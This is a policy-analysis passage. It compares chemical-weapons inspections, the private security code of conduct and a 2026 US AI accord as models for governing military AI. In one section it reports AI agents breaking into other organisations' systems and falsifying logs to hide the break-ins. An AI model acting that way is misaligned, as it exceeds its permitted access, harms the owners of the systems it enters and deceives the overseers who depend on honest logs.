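A company declares its chemicals to its own government. Every member state must have a national authority, which collects these declarations and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days after it ends. Forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due 60 days before the year they cover, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

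National law creates a company's duty to report and sets the penalties for lying, so the system depends on legislatures, some of which have been slow. By the end of 2024, 164 of the 193 members had reported passing a law to carry out the treaty, but only 128 had laws that covered all the basic measures, according to OPCW (2025).

Companies helped design the inspection regime, bear the expense of paperwork and disruptive inspections, and are liable for breaches in their national courts. But they have no vote in the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty, and only states can change the rules. The treaty therefore falls short of joint governance, though it comes much closer than the REAIM summits on military AI.

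### An ink factory that uses thiodiglycol

Ink makers use thiodiglycol as a solvent, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. The treaty lists it in part B of Schedule 2. The Verification Annex requires a declaration for any plant that produced, processed or consumed more than 1 tonne in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to do so in the next one (text published by NACWC, India's national authority). The threshold for routine inspection is 10 tonnes in any of those years (text published by the Federation of American Scientists).

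Suppose a factory uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2024 and 4 tonnes in each later year. The OPCW can inspect it until the end of 2027, because 2024 is one of the previous three years until then. From 2028 the factory only has to file declarations. A factory that never uses more than 800 kilograms a year reports nothing. Print shops that buy the finished ink usually have no duties either, because the members have agreed to exempt mixtures that are 30% thiodiglycol or less.

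Inspectors first visit a Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold within a year of its first declaration, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. They give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. They check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant does nothing the treaty forbids. At the ink factory, they could compare deliveries, stocks and production records. If the factory took in 12 tonnes and its ink and stocks account for only 7, the managers have to explain what happened to the other 5 tonnes.

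### Managed access and challenge inspections

Inspectors checking whether a plant makes poison gas may also learn its trade secrets, such as how it makes a dye. The treaty deals with this through managed access, which lets a site hide sensitive things from inspectors as long as it can still show that it complies. Managers can clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. They can also limit the analysis of samples to whether a chemical on the treaty's schedules is present, so that it doesn't reveal what else the samples contain. If managers refuse access to an area, the government must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing banned is there.

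In about 2001, DFAT's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia* reported that all inspections there had gone smoothly and that the authorities had protected companies' confidential information, though the Australian government was assessing its own work. The OPCW took samples at only six of its 200 industry inspections in 2024, fewer than the rules might suggest, so inspectors mostly rely on records, interviews and what they can see.

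Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. For other sites, a member can ask OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member state, as vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explains. The accused state has no right to refuse, though it may use managed access. OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

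No state has ever used its power to request a challenge inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has taken place, citing a 2021 source, and OPCW recorded no requests in 2024. A state that requested one would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and the accused state might retaliate with a request of its own. If the inspectors found nothing, they would appear to clear the accused. The United States also weakened the system in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but no one can measure that effect.

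### How much the inspectors cover

At the end of 2024, 80 states together had 5,502 declarable sites, 5,072 of them above the thresholds for inspection. That year OPCW inspected 39% of Schedule 1 sites, 18% of Schedule 2 sites and about 3% of general-purpose organic chemical plants. If it had chosen sites at random at those rates, a Schedule 2 site would have had about an 87% chance of at least one inspection in ten years, and a general-purpose plant about 27%. These ten-year estimates are rough because OPCW also considers risk and earlier visits when it selects sites.

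The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. A revised budget for 2027 would restore the pre-pandemic number, according to the *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* by Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. But the OPCW may not have the money. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget and planned to pause operations in December, The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported. By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution. The OPCW's annual budget is less than half the maximum value of the agreement that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in 2025.

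The declarations contain many mistakes. When OPCW compared exporters' and importers' figures for large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023, it found discrepancies in 567 of 807. More than half of the industry inspections in 2024 ended with a recommendation that the declaration include more information, though none left inspectors with what OPCW classes as an "uncertainty". Most of these errors are probably innocent, since an honest company can put a shipment in the wrong year, but they make it harder to spot a dishonest company.

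Rival countries accept the same inspections under the treaty, which no AI forum has achieved. According to the UN's disarmament office, the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024. An American manufacturer therefore can't complain that its Chinese competitors escape the rules. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members outside the treaty.

### Syria and Russia

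Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared a stockpile that the OPCW then helped destroy. Inspectors soon doubted that the declaration was complete. By the end of 2024, Syria had amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and many munitions. The OPCW had raised 26 problems with the declaration, and 19 were still unresolved.

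After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Syria's new government invited the inspectors in. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes how they visited undeclared sites and interviewed former officials. They have since found large quantities of lethal weapons that Assad's government never declared. The inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria did declare (OPCW, 2026), but they couldn't ensure that the declaration was complete.

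Members can restrict or suspend the rights of a state that breaks the rules, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Assad still did not reveal the hidden weapons. By October 2026 they had restored Syria's rights, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

Russia is a harder case because it is much more powerful. Britain accuses it of using Novichok, a nerve agent, in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Dutch military intelligence reported in July 2025 that Russian troops in Ukraine were dropping tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent, from drones to drive soldiers out of their trenches (IDSA, *Chemical and Biological News*, 2025). Two OPCW laboratories had already found tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench. The treaty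 allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. OPCW (2024) described this as the first war in which two treaty members accused each other of using chemical weapons.

OPCW members have responded mildly. In November 2025 Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, while Ukraine gained one, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The European Union has imposed sanctions on people and companies involved in using or spreading chemical weapons. Nothing suggests these measures have changed how Russia fights.

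*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar inspections for data centres, arguing that the OPCW's system makes covert programmes hard to keep undetected and provides clear consequences for breaches. Both claims are too generous, since Syria kept weapons hidden for over a decade and Russia remains a member with a vote. However, both cases involved state programmes rather than a private company deceiving inspectors at a declared plant, and the industry inspections may well be the stronger part of the regime. There is little evidence either way, because deterring companies from diverting chemicals produces no visible cases.

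### Comparing chemicals with AI

Researchers looking for precedents for AI inspections often turn to the CWC. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Ramiah and colleagues, who see controls on chemical precursors as a strong analogy for controls on computing power. It also cites Vermeer, who compared AI with four other technologies and concluded that no single precedent fits AI perfectly. How well the CWC fits depends on whether inspectors are examining chips, data centers or AI models.

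| Feature of the chemical regime | AI chips | Large data centres | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable quantities | Yes | Yes, by chips and power use | No, copies cost almost nothing |
| Fixed plants | Few factories, but chips are portable | Yes | No |
| Agreed ban on the weapon | No | No | No |
| Ways to hide trade secrets during inspection | Partly developed | Partly developed | Very difficult, because the file is the secret |

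Inspectors can count chips, and a government can set a threshold in units of computing power, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security did with its limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) for rented capacity. But a chip can switch between civilian and military work without any change in the count, whereas an ink factory uses up its thiodiglycol, so the same tonne can't also go into mustard gas. A data centre is therefore more like one of the treaty's general-purpose organic chemical plants than a stock of precursor, and those plants are among the ones the OPCW inspects least often.

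Thresholds for computing power would also go out of date. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol yield as much mustard gas today as they did in 1993, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In 2019, after the Novichok attack in England, states added chemicals to the CWC's schedules for the first time since the treaty took effect 22 years earlier. An AI treaty would have to update its thresholds much faster than that to be of any use.

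Like a chemical plant, a large data centre is fixed in place and easy to find, because it needs a big building and a lot of electricity. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so an inspectorate could begin with a few hundred sites, far fewer than the OPCW covers. It would be less likely to find small clusters built with smuggled chips, which pose the same problem as Syria's undeclared weapons.

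A model's weights can be moved out of the data centre that produced them, and running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a declared model and check later whether an army is still using the same version. The fingerprint wouldn't help them find an undeclared copy. Destroying the weights wouldn't prove that the model was gone, because the owner could have kept a backup.

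The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons themselves, so inspectors know what a violation looks like. States had prohibited the use of poison gas in war since 1925, and many armies had come to regard it as dispensable by the time states negotiated the convention. Military AI is generally legal, and governments that are buying it quickly have agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. If an inspector in a data centre found a model for choosing targets, the model would be lawful. Before inspections could work, states would have to agree on a ban on some kinds of military AI, or on a limit that inspectors could check from the hardware, such as the size of a training run.

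Managed access, which protects trade secrets during an inspection, would be harder to arrange in a data centre, because an inspector who sees the wrong screen might take away the product itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers are very protective of their models' architecture (the design of the network). Some cryptographic techniques can prove a fact about a computation without revealing the data, but according to the paper, earlier work on them did not keep the architecture private. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that the main problems would be manageable if researchers prepared in advance by developing secure ways to inspect chips. The trial inspections of the 1980s are a good precedent for that preparation, and a cloud company could host a similar trial without waiting for a treaty.

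Chemical companies earned little from poison gas, so they gave up almost nothing by supporting the ban. Palantir and the drone makers, by contrast, count armed forces among their main customers. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia earn most of their money from civilians and could afford to lose some military work. But the Pentagon can punish a supplier through its other customers, as Anthropic discovered, and governments now see AI companies as a source of national power, which is not how they saw dye and fertiliser makers in 1989.

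Trade could still give some AI companies a reason to accept inspections. Chemical makers tolerated inspections partly because the treaty protected their access to foreign customers. If inspections made the US government confident enough to license more chip exports to China, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to help design the inspections. The Chinese government would also have to want the chips, and it turned most of them away in 2026.

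## How states, companies and civil society run the private security code

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), a non-profit body in Geneva, is the closest working example of shared ownership in a military field. Private security companies, which guard embassies, mines, convoys and ships, often in or near war zones, share power in it equally with governments and civil society groups, and vote on the rules they follow. Chemical companies, by contrast, have no vote in the organisation that inspects them under a treaty.

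### From the Montreux Document to the association

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 people in Nisour Square in Baghdad while working for the US State Department. Iraqi courts could not try the guards because the occupation authorities had given foreign contractors immunity. A US jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

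Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross were already working with governments to clarify the law on such companies. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, China and Iraq, agreed on the Montreux Document. Its first part restates states' existing duties under international law, which depend on whether a state hires a company, hosts its operations or is its home. A government that hires guards, for instance, can't transfer its own obligations under the laws of war to the contractor. The second part recommends about 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record before licensing it. The document isn't a treaty and adds no new duties, which helps explain why more than 50 states now support it.

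Companies made their own commitments in November 2010, when 58 of them signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. Signatories promise to limit their use of force, vet and train their guards, report incidents and give people a way to complain. About 700 companies had signed by 2013, but nobody was checking whether they kept these promises.

Governments, companies and civil society groups founded ICoCA to check that companies follow the code. Representatives of 135 companies took part in its launch on 19 September 2013, according to ICoCA's *Oversight Mechanism for Private Security Service Providers Begins Operations* (2013), so most of the code's signatories had not yet joined. ICoCA's members took three more years to adopt the procedures it needed to become operational, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

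### Equal votes for three groups

ICoCA's *Articles of Association* gives governments, companies and civil society four seats each on the twelve-member board. A decision normally needs eight votes, including at least two from each group, so any three directors from the same group can block it. Governments and companies have eight votes between them, but they still need two civil society directors to agree.

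Each member has one vote in the yearly General Assembly, but ICoCA counts the votes of governments, companies and civil society separately. In a single count, the companies could outvote everyone else. Ordinary decisions need a majority in all three groups, and changes to the code need two-thirds in all three. If all ten member governments voted, four of them could block a change to the code that every company and civil society member wanted. Each group also elects its own directors, so companies can't choose which civil society representatives sit on the board.

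| Group | Members | Board seats | Share of ICoCA's 2024 income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 189 (April 2026) | 4 | 39% |
| Governments | 10 (April 2026) | 4 | 54% |
| Civil society organisations | 60 (October 2025) | 4 | None listed |
| Observers | 82 (October 2025) | None | None |

The observers include firms that audit security companies and customers of those companies, such as Rio Tinto and TotalEnergies. Governments must support the Montreux Document before they can join, and they commit to promoting the code through their own contracts. Civil society members must be independent of the member governments and security companies.

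Protecting each group in this way makes it easy to block the board's decisions. In April 2026 the board couldn't adopt any resolutions because too few industry directors attended, according to its minutes (ICoCA, 2026). A group could also stay away on purpose to avoid losing an argument, though nothing suggests that happened here.

ICoCA is also short of money. According to the accounts in ICoCA (2025), it spent about 2 million Swiss francs in 2024, took in less than 1.8 million and used more than half of its reserve. It averaged no more than ten full-time employees. Almost all the government money came from Britain, Switzerland and the United States. The US contribution nearly halved between 2023 and 2024, and ICoCA's list of funders for 2025 does not include the United States.

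### Certification, monitoring and complaints

To become certified, a company must first meet an outside standard that the board recognises, such as ISO 18788 for managing security operations. It then gives ICoCA further information about its effects on human rights and publicly commits to the code. The certificate lasts three years and covers the company's "systems and policies" rather than how its guards behave.

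At the end of October 2025, 85 of the 177 companies were certified. Another 22 were transitional members, which have passed a review of their policies and promised to obtain certification by a deadline. The other 70 were affiliates, some of which lack the capacity to meet an ISO standard. By April 2026 more than half of the companies were certified.

Companies write self-assessments, and ICoCA's staff compare them with public reports and information from local groups. The executive director can also order a field review. If the board finds a breach, it gives the company a deadline to correct it. A company that misses the deadline or doesn't cooperate in good faith faces suspension.

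Anyone who suffers harm can complain if they allege specific conduct that would violate the code. Staff tell them about other grievance procedures, including the company's own, and examine the company's procedure if the complainant says it is unfair. The board can recommend mediation or corrective action and can suspend or expel a company that refuses, but it can't award compensation. Before ICoCA existed, civil society groups asked for an independent complaints process that could "truly ensure remedy", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but the process they got was considerably weaker.

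By the end of 2025 ICoCA had, by its own count, received 57 complaints, 23 of them against member companies. It expelled 12 companies in 2021 (ICoCA, *member monitoring 2021 summary*, 2022), five in 2022 (ICoCA, *member monitoring 2022 summary*, 2023), none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. Of these 18 companies, three had failed to submit a self-assessment and three had not cooperated in good faith. The published tables give no reason for the other 12, so it is impossible to tell whether ICoCA has ever expelled a company for what its guards did.

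### The review of a gold mine in Tanzania

ICoCA keeps complaints confidential, so outsiders can't follow one from filing to outcome. The best-documented case began instead with an April 2024 letter in which United Nations human rights experts alleged abuses at North Mara, a gold mine in Tanzania operated by the Canadian company Barrick. According to ICoCA's *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025), the allegations also concerned SGA Tanzania, the private company that guards the mine. SGA Tanzania's parent company was a certified member of ICoCA, and Barrick was an observer.

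From 11 to 13 December 2024, ICoCA reviewed SGA's work at the mine, according to its summary report. It interviewed local civil society groups beforehand and then spoke to guards, mine managers, police and community representatives. It found no credible evidence that SGA had abused anyone. ICoCA gave SGA and Barrick a detailed report with recommendations and published a summary. In October 2025 it renewed SGA's certification until September 2028, according to the company's certificate.

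ICoCA assessed only the private guards, so the review could not establish who was responsible for violence at the mine. *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police* (Coumans, 2024) had collected accounts of violence by police there in 2023 and 2024. RAID, a British group that investigates corporate abuses, reports that the mine pays, equips, feeds and houses about 150 police officers. It also reports that Barrick disarmed an earlier contractor's guards, and that former security staff expected this to give the police a larger role. Local leaders told RAID that Barrick relied on the police to limit its legal liability.

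SGA may well have behaved properly. But if a customer hires certified guards and leaves most of the use of force to the police, the guards will pass a review that doesn't cover the worst violence at the site.

### Why customers give the code its force

ICoCA can't fine a company or revoke its licence. Its most serious sanction is expulsion, which harms a company only if customers insist on membership, as many now do. Staff told the board in April 2026 that tender requirements were largely responsible for ICoCA's growth, with certification increasingly necessary in Iraq and Somalia. Some Swiss embassies include the requirement in their contracts. Every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, a TotalEnergies project, has to be a member.

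Governments helped create this demand. Swiss law requires companies that offer security services abroad from Switzerland to be members, and Swiss public authorities may hire only members. When ICoCA was starting up, the US State Department said it expected to require membership from bidders for its next worldwide contract to protect diplomats. United Nations guidelines on hiring armed guards also require companies to have joined the code.

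Whether membership is worth the cost depends on how much of a company's revenue comes from customers who insist on it. As a rough example, take a company with yearly revenue of $10 million and a profit margin of 10%, for which membership, audits and extra training cost $100,000 a year. If these customers provide 30% of its revenue, membership protects $300,000 in profit. If they provide only 5%, it protects $50,000, and the company does better outside. The break-even point is 10%, so expulsion is a serious threat only to a company well above that share, and would save money for one below it.

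A purchasing requirement also eases the suppliers' dilemma that Anthropic faced at the Pentagon. When the customer accepts bids only from members, a company that pays for better training can't lose the contract to a cheaper competitor outside the code.

It is much harder to show that the code has made guards behave better. Independent evidence is scarce, and ICoCA's own reports mostly describe policies, training and membership. Its staff say they rarely find significant problems when they renew a certificate, but they are judging companies they have already approved. Members work in more than 100 countries and sea areas, yet there were only ten complaints against them in 2025. This may be because guards are behaving well, or because the people they harm have never heard of ICoCA.

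Companies that join may also have been more careful already. A good study would compare incidents at the same companies before and after a large customer began requiring membership, using records that the companies didn't compile themselves.

### Few governments, and no Wagner

Only ten governments belong to ICoCA, compared with 193 states in the chemical weapons treaty. Belize and Panama are the latest to join, and ICoCA's *PROMOTING RESPONSIBLE PRIVATE SECURITY* still listed the United States as a member in late November 2026. Russia and China are not members. ICoCA concedes in its April minutes that years of effort to recruit governments have had limited results. A small membership matters less if the members are large customers of security companies, but it leaves many countries where nobody requires companies to follow the code and the local regulator may be weak.

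The Russian company Wagner, which fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, also stayed outside the code. Defenders of the code can fairly reply that Wagner was closer to an army than to a guard service, so a code for guards was never going to control it. But the case also shows the limits of relying on customers, because neither the Russian government nor the African governments that hired Wagner to fight rebels had any interest in asking it for a human rights certificate.

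The tougher sanctions that critics want pose a similar difficulty, because an expelled company can keep working for customers who don't care about membership, and ICoCA loses its right to monitor the company. This is a reasonable argument for correcting companies before expelling them, but a poor one for keeping their breaches secret, since customers can't respond to breaches they don't know about.

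Chinese companies have joined ICoCA even though their government hasn't. The industry director for the Middle East, Asia and Australia is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. In 2025 a company asked ICoCA to recognise a Chinese national standard as a basis for certification. According to the board's October 2025 minutes, the standard overlaps 95% with ISO 18788 but replaces references to international law and to bodies like ICoCA with Chinese equivalents. A committee split 5–1 over the request, but the minutes don't record which side had the majority.

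Accepting the standard might bring more Chinese companies under ICoCA's monitoring, but it would also suggest that the standard's lack of references to international law didn't matter. An AI regime would face the same choice if Chinese developers offered test certificates under their own national rules.

### ICoCA's work on AI and surveillance

Security companies increasingly use drones, cameras and data analysis alongside guards, so ICoCA has begun to study the risks. ICoCA and the foundation ICT4Peace published a toolkit on responsible technology, and in March 2025 ICoCA held a workshop on surveillance tools, drones and AI. The working paper that followed recommends that ICoCA reach out to technology producers, develop human rights indicators for its monitoring and consider revising the code. In February 2026 ICoCA discussed surveillance and responsible technology with officials in Nigeria,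 according to *ICoCA Newsletter January March 2026* (2026).

Students at the Geneva Graduate Institute who wrote guidance on drones for ICoCA went further. They proposed that the code's definition of a security provider include technology companies that test warfare technology in conflict zones while giving military aid to one of the parties. This could bring some military AI suppliers under the code. But the amendments the board put forward in October 2025 concerned discrimination, the use of force and grievance procedures, and none mentioned AI.

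### What AI suppliers could copy

The voting rule would be the easiest part to transfer. A body for military AI could give states, developers and civil society four seats each and require support from all three groups. This would give developers a real say in the rules, which REAIM doesn't. It would also prevent them from writing the rules alone, the way Google wrote its principles.

Certifying a company's systems and policies also suits AI better than certifying a product. Developers replace their models far more often than every three years, so a certificate for one model would soon be useless. An auditor could check whether the developer tests each model before delivery, records failures and tells military customers about them. Companies would disclose more to the auditor than they do at a summit. However, a developer that follows good procedures can still produce a bad model.

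The size of the industry is a bigger difference. ICoCA has 189 companies, so if it expels one, a customer can hire another. The Pentagon had only eight suppliers on its classified networks in May 2026. It could manage without Anthropic, but developers would know that expelling two or three of them at once would be much harder.

Large companies would also have more influence over the body's budget. In 2024 the average company's dues provided less than 1% of ICoCA's income. If eight AI suppliers together paid the same 39% share, each would provide about 5%, and the staff would worry if one threatened to leave. But a small team could watch eight companies much more closely than ICoCA's employees can watch guards in 97 countries.

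Complaints would work badly for general-purpose software. A person beaten by a guard at a mine gate knows where it happened and may be able to identify the company. But if an army bombs a family's house after a model misreads an image, the family will probably never learn that a model was involved, so most reports would have to come from engineers and soldiers. In addition, ICoCA's members have to cooperate only as far as their contracts and the law allow, and that exception would cover almost everything on a classified network.

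A review of an AI developer could have the same gap as the review at North Mara. Inspectors might find that the company had tested its model carefully, even though the army was using it for something the tests didn't cover. Intermediaries add to the problem. ICoCA wants closer oversight of certified companies that pass work to smaller subcontractors. AI developers' models similarly reach armed forces through contractors that build them into their own products.

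The code had force because customers wanted security companies to accept more limits, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI suppliers accept fewer. Other governments could still require AI developers to join a similar scheme as a condition of their contracts, and so could the banks and hospitals that provide much of the developers' income. But a bank has much less reason to check what a developer sells to an army than to check whether its own chatbot is reliable. TotalEnergies, by contrast, requires membership from the guards on its own pipeline, where any abuse would damage its reputation.

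## The 2026 White House accord and the US–China incident channel

In the summer of 2026, AI developers faced a reputational problem because their AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had been breaking into other organisations' computers. The problem had little to do with the military. By the end of September, six companies had signed an accord on safety controls with President Trump, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

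### Rogue agents and the calls for outside evaluators

During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A month earlier, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Anthropic also reported that its agents had hacked other companies' systems.

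If a similar agent on a military network strayed into a rival's systems during a crisis, the rival might reasonably take the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

People in the industry were already asking for a slower pace. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, coordinate on how fast they advance, and support cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Trump dismissed the concerns and blamed "negative forces" for raising them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

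Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff could learn things that no test report contains, such as why a training run went wrong, but the company can make them leave at any time.

A company can host evaluators on its own, but if it slows down alone, it falls behind its rivals, much as a Pentagon supplier that insists on limits alone loses the contract. A private agreement among developers to slow down together might breach antitrust law. Amodei's other two proposals therefore depend on governments.

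OpenAI had asked for government involvement in June. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the company argues that choices about frontier AI belong in democratic processes, and points out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. This is a good argument for joint governance, because a developer may know how its model fails while an intelligence agency knows who is trying to exploit the failure.

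### What the six companies signed

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. "Super Intelligence", often shortened to SI, is the Trump administration's new name for AI. The accord is a single page, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

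Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well they do what the developer intends) during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
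2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal and external checkers and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies made the promise about hacking in response to the summer's break-ins. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

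The accord is modest compared with Amodei's essay. An outside auditor may visit once a year, whereas an embedded evaluator would be there when something goes wrong. The companies will discuss safety practices but made no commitment on how fast they develop new models. The accord also doesn't cover other countries.

### Who picks the auditor and who sees the findings

The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate the fee and scope. The findings go to the board committee. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish them or send them to the government, so the Pentagon wouldn't automatically hear about a fault in a model its staff use, though it could ask for the reports in its contracts.

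*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. For some plants, the experimenters instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their plants went on to pollute less.

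Pollution audits are an inexact comparison for AI because a second visit can check whether a pollution reading is correct, while evaluators still disagree about how to test a frontier model. The choice of auditor probably matters more for AI, because a lenient auditor is harder to catch.

The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The private security code has a similar limit, since a certificate covers a company's policies and systems rather than how its guards behave. But those companies at least have to meet an outside standard.

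In 2023 the Biden administration secured similar voluntary commitments from seven companies and then from eight more (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Those companies promised some independent testing before release and agreed to share information about risks with governments. The 2026 accord adds the internal team and the board committee, which could make someone inside the company answerable for the checks. But its four commitments omit the promise to share information with governments, which would have been more useful for governing military AI.

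### Military use

None of the four commitments mentions military use. The commitment to monitor models "during training and deployment" could in principle cover deployment on a classified network, but an outside auditor would need security clearances and the Pentagon's permission to inspect the model.

In the accord, the companies promised that their technology would behave as intended, so a model that selected targets exactly as its developer and customer wanted would comply. Even a thorough audit would therefore not help decide whether a person must approve a strike or whether a supplier may refuse certain work, the questions that divide suppliers and armed forces. Amodei signed the accord four days after a court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic over the second question.

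Several important military suppliers also did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon provide cloud services on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Palantir, which had joined the 2023 commitments, runs the Pentagon's target-recognition software.

The promise about hacking still matters to armed forces. A developer that learns to stop its agents from attacking websites they weren't told to attack will have a safer product to sell to a military cyber command. The accord could make frontier models more reliable for every customer without restricting how customers use them.

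### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

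The Force coordinates federal policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report would be due around 1 February 2027.

Nothing the White House has released gives the Force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Clayton has said the Force will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. A former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, he points to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry.

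Finance is a better model than the accord suggests. Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose their own auditors too, but the law requires them to publish audited accounts, and a public board inspects the audit firms. Bank supervisors can order a bank to hold more capital if they don't trust its risk model. Regulators could safely work closely with the banks because they could use these powers if they needed to. Clayton has no similar power over a developer that ignores its auditor.

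The government has also been slow to tell outsiders what it expects. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the largest developers met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but the rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller companies. This secrecy favours companies that already meet with officials, because other developers can't follow rules they haven't seen.

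### Self-policing or a first step

Trump said that the companies would "self-police" under the accord and called the document "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Critics also call the accord self-policing. It sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks its promises, and outsiders may never find out about the breach.

The companies are only partly to blame for this. Some industry leaders had asked for federal regulation, and Trump ruled it out. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the accord doesn't stop the companies from publishing their audits or letting a third party choose the auditors, so a company that wants regulation and fears careless rivals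 could do both now.

A signed promise might have an indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so over broken privacy promises. A developer that advertised outside audits it never held could face a similar case. But the commission would need evidence, and its chairman helps lead the Force that is supposed to work with these companies.

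The strongest argument for the accord as a first step is that lawmakers could build on it. Congress could make the four layers compulsory, have a public body assign the auditors and require companies to report serious findings to the government. The signatories have already said that regulation may make sense, which would make it awkward for them to lobby against such a law. But the accord could also make such a law less likely, because companies can cite it as proof that none is needed, and the president agrees with them.

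As it stands, the accord mainly helps developers govern themselves better. Trump signed it, but its four commitments assign no tasks to the government, which therefore shares very little of the responsibility.

### The dialogue and channel with China

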